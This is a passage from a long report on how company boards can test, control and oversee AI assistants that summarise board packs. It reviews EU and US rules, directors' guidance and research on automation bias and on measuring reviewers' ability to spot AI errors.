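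The main drawback is that someone has to read the whole pack. A company is unlikely to do this for every meeting, but could do it once for ten old packs. With an old acquisition, the board also knows what happened next, so if the largest customer left, the warning clearly belongs on the list. Even a perfect score would not show that the pack itself was complete.

### Retesting and keeping logs

Ten old packs with twelve listed facts each give the company a 120-fact test, which it can repeat whenever the vendor changes the model or somebody changes the system prompt. If the old version found 90 facts and the new one finds 87, the difference could easily be chance. A fall to 70 would be a good reason to stop using the new version until the vendor has explained the fall. The company should run each pack several times because a model can give different answers to the same question. Comparing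 versions is easiest while both are available, and Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) lists concurrent access to old and new models among the terms in GSA's first draft, from March 2026.

To find out why an answer was bad, the company needs a log of the model version, the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the question and the answer. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that GSA's clause requires systems that retrieve documents or work in steps to give the customer a summary of the steps they record. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, which is sensible because such explanations can be incomplete.

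Logs also create a legal risk, because opponents in a lawsuit may obtain directors' questions. Bell mentions a product that lets boards delete transcripts once they have the minutes, but notes that the AI then can't draw on past discussions. Mondaq's note on boards' own use of AI recommends deletion schedules that stop automatically when the company has a legal duty to preserve evidence. It also warns that data held by a vendor may sometimes remain available for litigation despite the user's deletion settings. A company could keep its record of prompts, sources and model versions permanently and delete directors' conversations after a fixed period. It could then still investigate the system years later, but not reconstruct what a particular director asked.

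### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes some of these controls compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name, to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify what input data the system needs.

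Article 26(4) binds deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work. A deployer must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A company that chose the documents for such a system would therefore be responsible for that choice. But the deployer is normally the company as a whole, so the article does not settle whether the board or management should choose the documents.

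These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Summarising a board pack is not on the list, so most board assistants will fall outside both articles even then. But the list includes AI for selecting job candidates and for evaluating workers' performance, so a company that used AI to shortlist candidates for chief executive could well be covered. Bell cites a report that Lloyds' boardroom agent may assess the performance of executives and employees, a use that could bring a board tool within the Act.

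Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general assistant so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. It is unclear whether a director would trigger this by asking an assistant which of two executives should succeed the chief executive. A company not covered by the Act can still use Article 13 as a checklist when it buys a board assistant, and the board learns something useful if the vendor can't state the product's accuracy.

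### What directors' institutes advise

Boards not covered by the Act have to rely mainly on voluntary guidance. Bell points out that two prominent international AI standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD AI Principles, don't directly address directors' use of AI in the boardroom. Guidance from institutes for directors and company secretaries is more relevant to that use.

Lumsden describes the second version of the AI governance guide that AICD produced with the University of Technology Sydney. The Straits Times' *New guide lays out how Singapore boards should oversee AI* (2026) reports on a 116-page guide from the Singapore Institute of Directors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Governance* (2026) summarises guidance from Britain's Chartered Governance Institute. The Governance Institute of Australia's *Advocating For You* draws lessons for company secretaries from the Star judgment.

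| Institute | Date | Main subject | Advice relevant to AI's inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICD | June 2026 | Oversight of the company's AI | Questions and red flags on strategy, governance structure, practices and enablers |
| Singapore Institute of Directors | July 2026 | Oversight of the company's AI | Levels of AI knowledge for directors; "hard red lines" where AI may not decide |
| Chartered Governance Institute | November 2026 | The board's own digital tools | Human oversight of AI output, use of personal AI tools, ownership and retention of records |
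| Governance Institute of Australia | 2026 | Lessons from the Star case | Boards should control the information they receive; minutes may need to record significant questions and management's answers |

The British guidance applies most directly to a director's own use of an assistant, since it covers personal AI tools and recommends actions before, during and after meetings. The Singapore guide sets a higher standard for directors' skills, recommending that all of them understand basic AI terms, that several know enough to challenge management, and that at least one has deep expertise. Lumsden would require less, as he thinks boards need confidence that management understands the technology but don't have to become technical experts. His standard may be adequate for supervising the company's AI projects, but it is less suitable for an assistant meant to help directors question management,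 because directors can't then rely on management's understanding to protect them.

The Singapore institute developed its guide with OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sell AI to companies, so some caution is warranted. But the guide also warns boards that the numbers of licences and prompts are weak evidence of business value, and that warning is unlikely to serve a vendor's interests.

The advice is mostly about process, such as who may use which tools and what records to keep. A board will probably have to decide for itself how many claims to check and how many omissions to tolerate.

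### When a customer specifies what AI may say

US federal agencies buy language models similar to those company boards buy, and they have gone further than most customers in specifying what AI should tell them. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out two principles. As director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025) turned them into purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

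The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, documentation on the model or system, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, features that cite sources, and details of any changes a reseller has made to the developer's model. Vought tells them to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency should be able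 to end the contract. The rules lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. The Department of Energy (2026) has passed them on in guidance for its own purchases.

Supporters argue that the rules will make federal AI more reliable and help maintain public trust. A customer is surely entitled to specify what it buys, and without a specification the model would still reflect its developer's choices. Many critics object to the standard rather than to the testing. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says that agencies should evaluate models for bias. But she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the phrase to reject content they dislike. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, calls the requirement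 for unbiased AI technically and contractually unworkable.

GSA has made some concessions to the critics. Its first draft also forbade AI systems to refuse requests because of a vendor's own discretionary policies, according to *GSA's New AI Clause* (Mondaq). The final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (Mondaq, 2026). But FedScoop reports that the government may still test models for unsolicited ideological content and suspend their use at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers this a better balance, though he thinks an administration could still interpret the clause broadly to put political pressure on vendors.

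A board would have trouble enforcing a rule that its assistant must be neutral, because every one-page summary of an acquisition has to put some facts before others. The exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see is more useful. A board could forbid anyone to build a view into its assistant unless directors can see it. This would rule out a hidden instruction to begin with the strategic benefits, but a director could still openly ask for the case against the deal.

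Boards could also adapt Vought's example of a bias test, which uses paired prompts. The vendor could have the assistant summarise the same proposal twice, once with the chief executive named as its sponsor and once with a junior manager. If the risks appear lower down in the chief executive's version, the assistant has a bias that matters to the board.

The critics' worry about political pressure applies to companies too. A chief executive who could decide what counts as neutral for the board's AI assistant might treat criticism of his strategy as bias and have it removed.

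### Who controls the controllers?

If management's staff configure the board's assistant, an administrator could change the system prompt after the board has approved it. The company secretary seems the natural person to control the settings, since the Governance Institute of Australia describes company secretaries as directly accountable to the board. But Star's company secretary, Paula Martin, was also its general counsel, and directors could hardly have relied on an assistant she controlled to find what she had not told them.

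Company accounts offer a partial model. Management prepares them, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of an American listed company to appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor. A board committee could similarly hold the contract for the AI assistant and choose who tests it. The software could notify every director of any change to the model, system prompt or source list, without letting management turn the notices off. Management also shouldn't be able to read directors' questions, because a director might not ask whether the chief executive's past forecasts were accurate if his staff could see the question.

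These arrangements take power from management, but a director who knows far more about AI than the rest could end up deciding what her colleagues read. The Singapore guide recommends having such an expert but also cautions boards against leaving AI oversight to a few people. All directors should therefore be able to see the settings and the test results, even if only one fully understands the technology.

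Someone also has to check the tester, but the series of checkers doesn't have to be endless. Another checker is worth paying for only if he has different interests from the last one or compares the output with evidence that the last one didn't control. An internal auditor who reports to the finance director and checks the assistant against management's papers adds little protection against management. An outside tester who reports to the committee can compare old summaries with what later happened to the acquisitions, which is evidence that neither management nor the vendor can easily alter.

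## Do people with the final say judge for themselves?

Even if a board controls every setting of its AI assistant, its directors still have to weigh the assistant's advice and information. Researchers have hardly studied whether directors do so. They know more about laboratory subjects, doctors, job-centre staff, judges and managers who received advice from a machine but had the final say.

### Two ways to follow a machine too far

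Automation bias takes two forms. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output despite contrary evidence, and an error of omission by missing something the machine did not flag. Suppose the assistant says that no customer can leave after the acquisition. A director who has read the warning on page 312 that one can, but votes yes because the assistant's answer sounded certain, makes an error of commission. If the assistant instead never mentions the customer and she doesn't look, she makes an error of omission.

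For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. They missed events the aid did not flag, and followed its instructions even when reliable instruments contradicted them. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

Errors of omission are probably the greater danger for a board, since they are harder to catch. But experiments with chatbots mostly measure how many people accept planted wrong answers, so they reveal more about errors of commission.

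Heavy workload is an obvious cause of both errors. Trust earned by past accuracy is harder to deal with because it can be reasonable. If a proper check takes ten minutes and one answer in a hundred is seriously wrong, a director needs nearly 17 hours on average to find each serious error. She will sensibly check less, and may not go back to checking more when the vendor changes the model.

The AI's answer can also anchor a director's own estimate. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people can mistake fluent, confident and personal language for accuracy or expertise. Disagreeing is also socially harder than agreeing, because a director usually has to explain herself only when she objects.

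### What people do with a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested errors of commission with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The third experiment, with 450 people, used the same method but paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right.

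| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Rejected the AI's wrong answer after consulting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

Participants in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. They adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. About 73% of the answers they rejected were wrong. Across all puzzles, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by about 12.

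Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny and lets it override her own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which she hands over a particular task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking. In their pooled data, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every instance of following a wrong answer as surrender.

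That count is probably too high, because the wrong answer was always the one people tend to reach by themselves, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. Someone could have reached 10 cents through her own faulty reasoning and then seen that the chatbot agreed. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence that the chatbot changed people's answers for the worse.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed 72% of the wrong answers they saw, about the same as people without a timer (75%). But when they rejected a wrong answer, they were more likely to replace it with another wrong one. A director who reads her papers the night before the meeting may likewise distrust the assistant and still lack the time to find a better answer.

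Directors know the business, so they may resist wrong answers more than these participants did. Participants who scored higher on a test of reasoning, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, resisted wrong answers better, while those who trusted AI more did worse. But an acquisition, unlike a puzzle, has no answer that anyone can check. Newer models make fewer mistakes on puzzles than GPT-4o did, but this may only give users more reason to stop checking.

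### Doctors and executives

Experts can also defer to wrong advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment on doctors by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, *Do as AI say* (2021). Radiologists and less specialised doctors read chest X-rays along with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors' diagnoses significantly less accurate, whichever label it carried. The radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower, but its errors still misled them. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be deference to advice of any kind, including advice from a bank.

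Relying on AI may also weaken the skill a person needs to disagree with it. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who had repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. Many directors are former executives who built their judgment over decades without AI, but their successors may have had less practice.

In the experiment closest to the boardroom, described in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Research*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that each of them saw a recent price chart and made a private forecast. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to peers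 became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because every forecast concerned the same company, and a sharp rise in its shares would have made the optimists look right. The advice may also have been biased, in which case the managers' only mistake was to accept it. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models extend past trends too far and are too optimistic when they forecast share returns. Even so, a board that asks a chatbot about a target's prospects could receive similar advice.

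### Officials who rarely said no

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The system applied a fixed formula to the answers to 24 questions and was not AI in today's sense. Caseworkers could reject the result, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, report that staff corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the figure at just under 1%, based on early statistics.

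Many caseworkers did not trust the formula, despite these numbers. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low number of overrides mainly to lack of time, but also to fear of supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The software added to the pressure by requiring caseworkers to justify their decisions only when they disagreed with its result.

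Staff also entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions themselves, and some used this to steer the result without overriding it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, conclude that reluctance to override depended on context, and that caseworkers worked around the system without openly correcting it. The override rate, the share of outputs that people reject or change, therefore understated how much caseworkers influenced the results. A director can do something similar by rewording her question until the assistant agrees with her.

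### Judges who went their own way

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial of risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release people after arrest or require cash bail. The scores estimated the risk that a person would miss a court date or commit a new crime. Preliminary data in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) showed that giving judges the scores had little overall effect on their decisions. There were tentative signs that judges given the scores were more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and harsher towards men with high scores.

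*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences for serious crimes in response to risk scores, but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. The 2019 version of the paper also noted that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. A review of this literature, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that such aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

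A judge may have good reasons to depart from a risk score. The score predicts crime, but a judge may also care whether a sentence is deserved, and might be lenient with a 19-year-old whose youth raises his score. Directors can likewise have good reasons to reject a correct forecast. An AI might rightly predict that closing a factory would raise profits, and the board might keep it open because of a promise to the staff.

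The contrast with Poland is probably due largely to differences between the jobs. Judges are used to deciding against the advice they receive, and no supervisor reviews each of their decisions. Directors are similar to judges in status, but like caseworkers they have many matters to get through and must explain their objections.

### When people reject good advice

Deference is harder to fix because people also make the opposite error of ignoring good advice. Research that Shaw and Nave cite found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, though they frequently prefer algorithms to human judgment on structured tasks. One embarrassing error in front of the board could lead directors to ignore an assistant whose judgment is usually better than theirs.

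Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of over 100 experiments, mostly with AI from before chatbots. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. Automation bias can't explain the losses where the AI was better, because people who always followed the AI would have matched its performance.

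That review is now mainly of historical interest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did a similar review for generative AI, covering 420 papers, almost none of which were in the older one. People with AI did better than people without it, with an effect size of 0.53, so the average assisted person would outperform about 70% of unaided people. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The effect size for that gap was 0.35, slightly larger than in the older review.

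These averages need some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, and the results varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

A simple example shows how someone can rely on AI too little. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a director alone gets 70 right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions, and the assistant will be right on 27 of those. If she overrules it on a random half of the 34, she ends up with 80 correct answers, worse than if she had always agreed. To beat the assistant she has to overrule it mainly on the seven questions where it is wrong. More overriding is an improvement only if she can tell which those are. (Whether she should decide such questions at all is another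 matter.)

### Does human oversight make bad systems respectable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from research of this kind. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that the evidence shows people can't do the job these policies give them. In his view, the policies therefore provide a false sense of security, make faulty systems look legitimate, and let agencies and vendors escape accountability for the harm. Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

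The Polish case supports much of this. Officials at the labour ministry had tuned the formula to put 20% of unemployed people in one profile, 60% in another and 20% in the last, rather than to estimate what each person needed. They later quietly changed the proportions to 15%, 70% and 15%, which they estimated would affect the profiles of hundreds of thousands of people. A caseworker interviewing one person could not have detected a quota, yet anyone who complained about the system could be told that a human made the final decision.

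Outside institutions ended the system, as Green would have hoped. Campaigners obtained the scoring rules, the state audit office criticised the system, and the human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal. But in 2018 the Tribunal objected to where the government had set out its rules on personal data, not to the quotas, so such institutions can also miss the main problem.

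Defenders of human oversight reply that Green has found poor versions of it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, calls human oversight a fundamental safeguard and criticises EU law for neglecting its quality. *How Context Matters*, another article on the Polish system, traces caseworkers' behaviour to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as well as to the limits of human attention. Managers could change several of these, for example by giving staff more time or by ending the practice of requiring reasons only from those who disagree with the system.

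Imperfect reviewers can also be useful. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected only a fifth of the wrong answers they saw, but most of their rejections were justified. Green's worry about false security still applies, however. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer corrects a fifth of its errors, 8% of the decisions remain wrong. An unreviewed system that is wrong 5% of the time would be better, but an agency may prefer the reviewed one because a human signs off on it.

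His argument applies less directly to boards because directors can refuse an assistant and are answerable for their decision, whereas an unemployed person did not choose the formula that sorted her. But shareholders and courts may be reassured to hear that the board made the decision, even if no director could have caught the assistant's mistake.

### What has improved people's judgment

Some experimental evidence supports making people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, known as cognitive forcing functions. Participants had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask to see it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's recommendation did. But participants gave the lowest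 ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mainly to those who already enjoyed thinking hard. Directors who dislike such a feature can ask the company secretary to turn it off.

Deciding first takes a director little more than the time she needs to form a view. It does not guarantee that she will resist bad advice, though, since the executives in the Nvidia experiment had all made private forecasts before ChatGPT misled them. A first view is more useful if she writes down her reasons for it, because she can then check whether the assistant has given her a new fact or only sounded confident.

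The evidence that explanations help people judge AI advice is encouraging but indirect. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it explained its answers. They call the comparison exploratory, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. Better performance on average also doesn't mean that people reject more bad advice. People followed most of the wrong answers from Shaw and Nave's chatbot, even though it gave a reason for each one.

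Short training can backfire. McGlauflin (2023) reports in *Fortune* on a BCG study in which some participants had a 30-minute session on ChatGPT's limitations and how to write prompts for it. On a business problem, AI lowered their performance more than it did for untrained people, apparently because the session had made them overconfident. The study is old, and half an hour on prompts is very different from practice at finding errors. Still, boards should be wary of treating a vendor's briefing as a safeguard.

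Pay combined with feedback had the clearest effect. People rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers instead of 20%, and also followed slightly more of its correct ones. The pay was only 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. But the same people got 64% right without AI and only 46% when the AI was wrong, so wrong advice still lowered their accuracy at least as much as it lowered the unpaid group's.

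The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Money alone may not be enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happened even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. Feedback is harder to arrange for a board, which may wait years to learn whether an acquisition was a mistake. Directors could instead spend two hours a year practising on old board packs with planted errors, and see at once which errors they missed.

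Accountability can make people more or less likely to judge for themselves. In a later study (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and both groups made fewer automation errors. Caseworkers using the Polish software had to answer only for disagreeing with it, which encouraged them to agree. A chair who asks only the dissenting directors for reasons creates the same incentive, and could remove it by asking every director.

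Dividing the work between people and AI may also help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled different parts of a task, though this comparison is exploratory too. On a board, the assistant might find every contract that a change of ownership would affect, while the directors judge how much losing each one would matter. The directors would then spend less time reviewing the AI's opinion and more time on a question it had not answered.

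### From one reader to a whole board

Nearly all of these results come from people who decided alone, whereas directors discuss a proposal before they vote. Suppose each of eight directors has a 20% chance of rejecting a wrong recommendation, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and they judge independently. There is an 83% chance that at least one rejects it, but only about a 1% chance that a majority does. If pay and feedback raised each director's chance to 42%, a majority would reject it about 21% of the time. Most of the protection therefore has to come from one doubtful director persuading the rest during discussion.

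The Nvidia experiment gives some reason to hope that discussion with peers can undo the effect of ChatGPT's advice. In a summary reprinted by the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), the researchers suggest that the useful scepticism of peers made forecasts more cautious, while ChatGPT's authoritative voice and detail went unchecked. But the experiment does not show whether discussion can do this, because the managers who talked to peers had not consulted ChatGPT.

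In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues compared how groups and individuals used AI advice to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, although they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. The groups were not boards, and members of a newly formed group may be less willing to argue than directors who have worked together for years.

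Long acquaintance can also make directors think alike. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (2025) describes an executive team, led by Markus Giesswein, whose members could almost finish each other's sentences. They tried ChatGPT in their meetings, and its long lists prompted them to consider options they might have missed. The article attributes most of the benefit to interrupting the team's habits, especially when they discussed closing their factories. The trial was informal and had no comparison group, so a blunt outsider might have helped them just as much.

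The findings on individuals probably apply best to the time a director spends reading board papers alone, though the exact percentages do not carry over. The findings are a poor guide to the board's vote because directors can discuss the decision first. Discussion could correct one director's error if a colleague has read the papers differently, but if every director arrives with the same AI answer, it may only make them more certain of that answer.

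## How can independent judgment be verified?

When a director votes the way her AI assistant recommended, the minutes record only the vote. Someone who asks whether the judgment was her own could mean any of three things:

- **Power:** she could have decided otherwise, and her decision would have counted.
- **Examination:** she looked into the matter herself and did more than read the AI's answer.
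- **Influence:** her reasoning affected her vote, so a different conclusion would have led her to vote differently.

A director may have the power to reject an AI's recommendation but never look into it. Another may read all 400 pages of a board pack, conclude that the price is too high, and still vote yes because the AI gave the deal a high score. She examined the matter, but her reasoning had no influence on her vote.

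Agreement with the AI doesn't disprove any of the three. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with 95% of its answers. Disagreement doesn't prove much either, since a director may reject a recommendation just to look independent. Influence is the hardest to verify because it concerns what the director would have done if she had reached a different conclusion, which nobody can observe in a single vote.

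### What the law accepts as human involvement

Some laws treat a machine's decisions more strictly than a person's, so they have to define what counts as human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is the best known. It applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are unlawful unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities finalised in 2018, human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

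The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score but kept the details of the calculation secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score is too low. The CJEU held that a score with such a "determining role" is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise applicants would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank generally would not know how the score was calculated.

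The bank's formal right to lend anyway therefore did not take the score outside Article 22. But the court set no percentage, and it did not look at what any bank employee had done with an application. A loan officer who studied every file and always agreed with the score would produce the same refusals as one who followed the score without studying any. The test in *SCHUFA* is how much a score matters, which helps protect borrowers but doesn't show whether anyone examined the case.

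Article 22 still applies unchanged, although the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package in October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

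Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the design of high-risk systems. Providers must build them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires companies that use a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Articles 14 and 26 address whether reviewers have the power and means to examine outputs, but a system's design can comply with Article 14 even if its reviewer accepts every output in two seconds. The Act is stricter about some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, and normally requires two people to verify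 each match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

California has a more explicit test of human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the reviewer must know how to use and interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026 (the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*), and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 (the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025).

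The agency's first draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which could have included much advisory AI. After public comments, the agency narrowed the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) calls the result relatively narrow. The rules now apply only to significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs and healthcare, that a business makes without human involvement. A business that adds a qualified reviewer therefore does not have to give people notice and a way to opt out, which gives it a reason to have a reviewer at least on paper.

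A newer Californian law gives workers stronger protection. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that from July 2027 employers may not rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relies primarily on an AI's output, a person must corroborate it from the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If that person cannot corroborate the output, the employer cannot use it. This reverses the usual position, in which an output stands unless somebody objects. But the law does not define "primarily relies", so an employer could claim that the AI was only one of several factors.

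All these rules protect people who are the subject of a decision, such as borrowers, job applicants and workers. Board decisions such as acquisitions are seldom about a particular person, so the rules will seldom cover a board's AI assistant. A Californian board that dismissed its chief executive because of an AI assessment might be an exception, since chief executives are usually employees. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) accept that the Act does not directly regulate boards, but argue that its oversight and traceability requirements will affect what courts expect of directors. A board that wants a minimum standard now could adopt California's three elements, because they require the reviewer to look at something besides the output.

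### The override rate and the ability to spot errors

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, because a company only has to count how often people reject the AI's output. But a good reviewer and a useless one can have the same rate. If 20 out of 100 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 and a reviewer who rejects 20 at random both have an override rate of 20%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
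|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 20 | 17 | 5 |
| Right outputs rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 20 |
| Override rate | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 3 | 15 |
| Outputs judged correctly, out of 100 | 89 | 65 |
| d′ | about 2.3 | 0 |

Reviewer B rejects a quarter of the wrong outputs and a quarter of the right ones. She could get about the same results by rejecting a quarter of all outputs at random. If she had accepted every output, she would have made more correct judgments, 80 in total.

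The last row is a measure from signal-detection theory, pronounced "d-prime". Imagine that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that she rejects any output above a certain threshold. Her suspicion of wrong outputs follows one bell curve and her suspicion of right outputs follows another. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is

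d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For Reviewer A this is z(0.85) − z(0.10), or 1.04 + 1.28, which is about 2.3. For Reviewer B the two shares are equal, so the result is zero.

This measure separates a reviewer's ability from her willingness to reject. A reviewer as able as Reviewer A but more suspicious might reject 19 of the wrong outputs and 20 of the right ones. Her d′ would also be about 2.3, but her override rate would be 39%. Whether her approach is better depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong output than to reject a right one.

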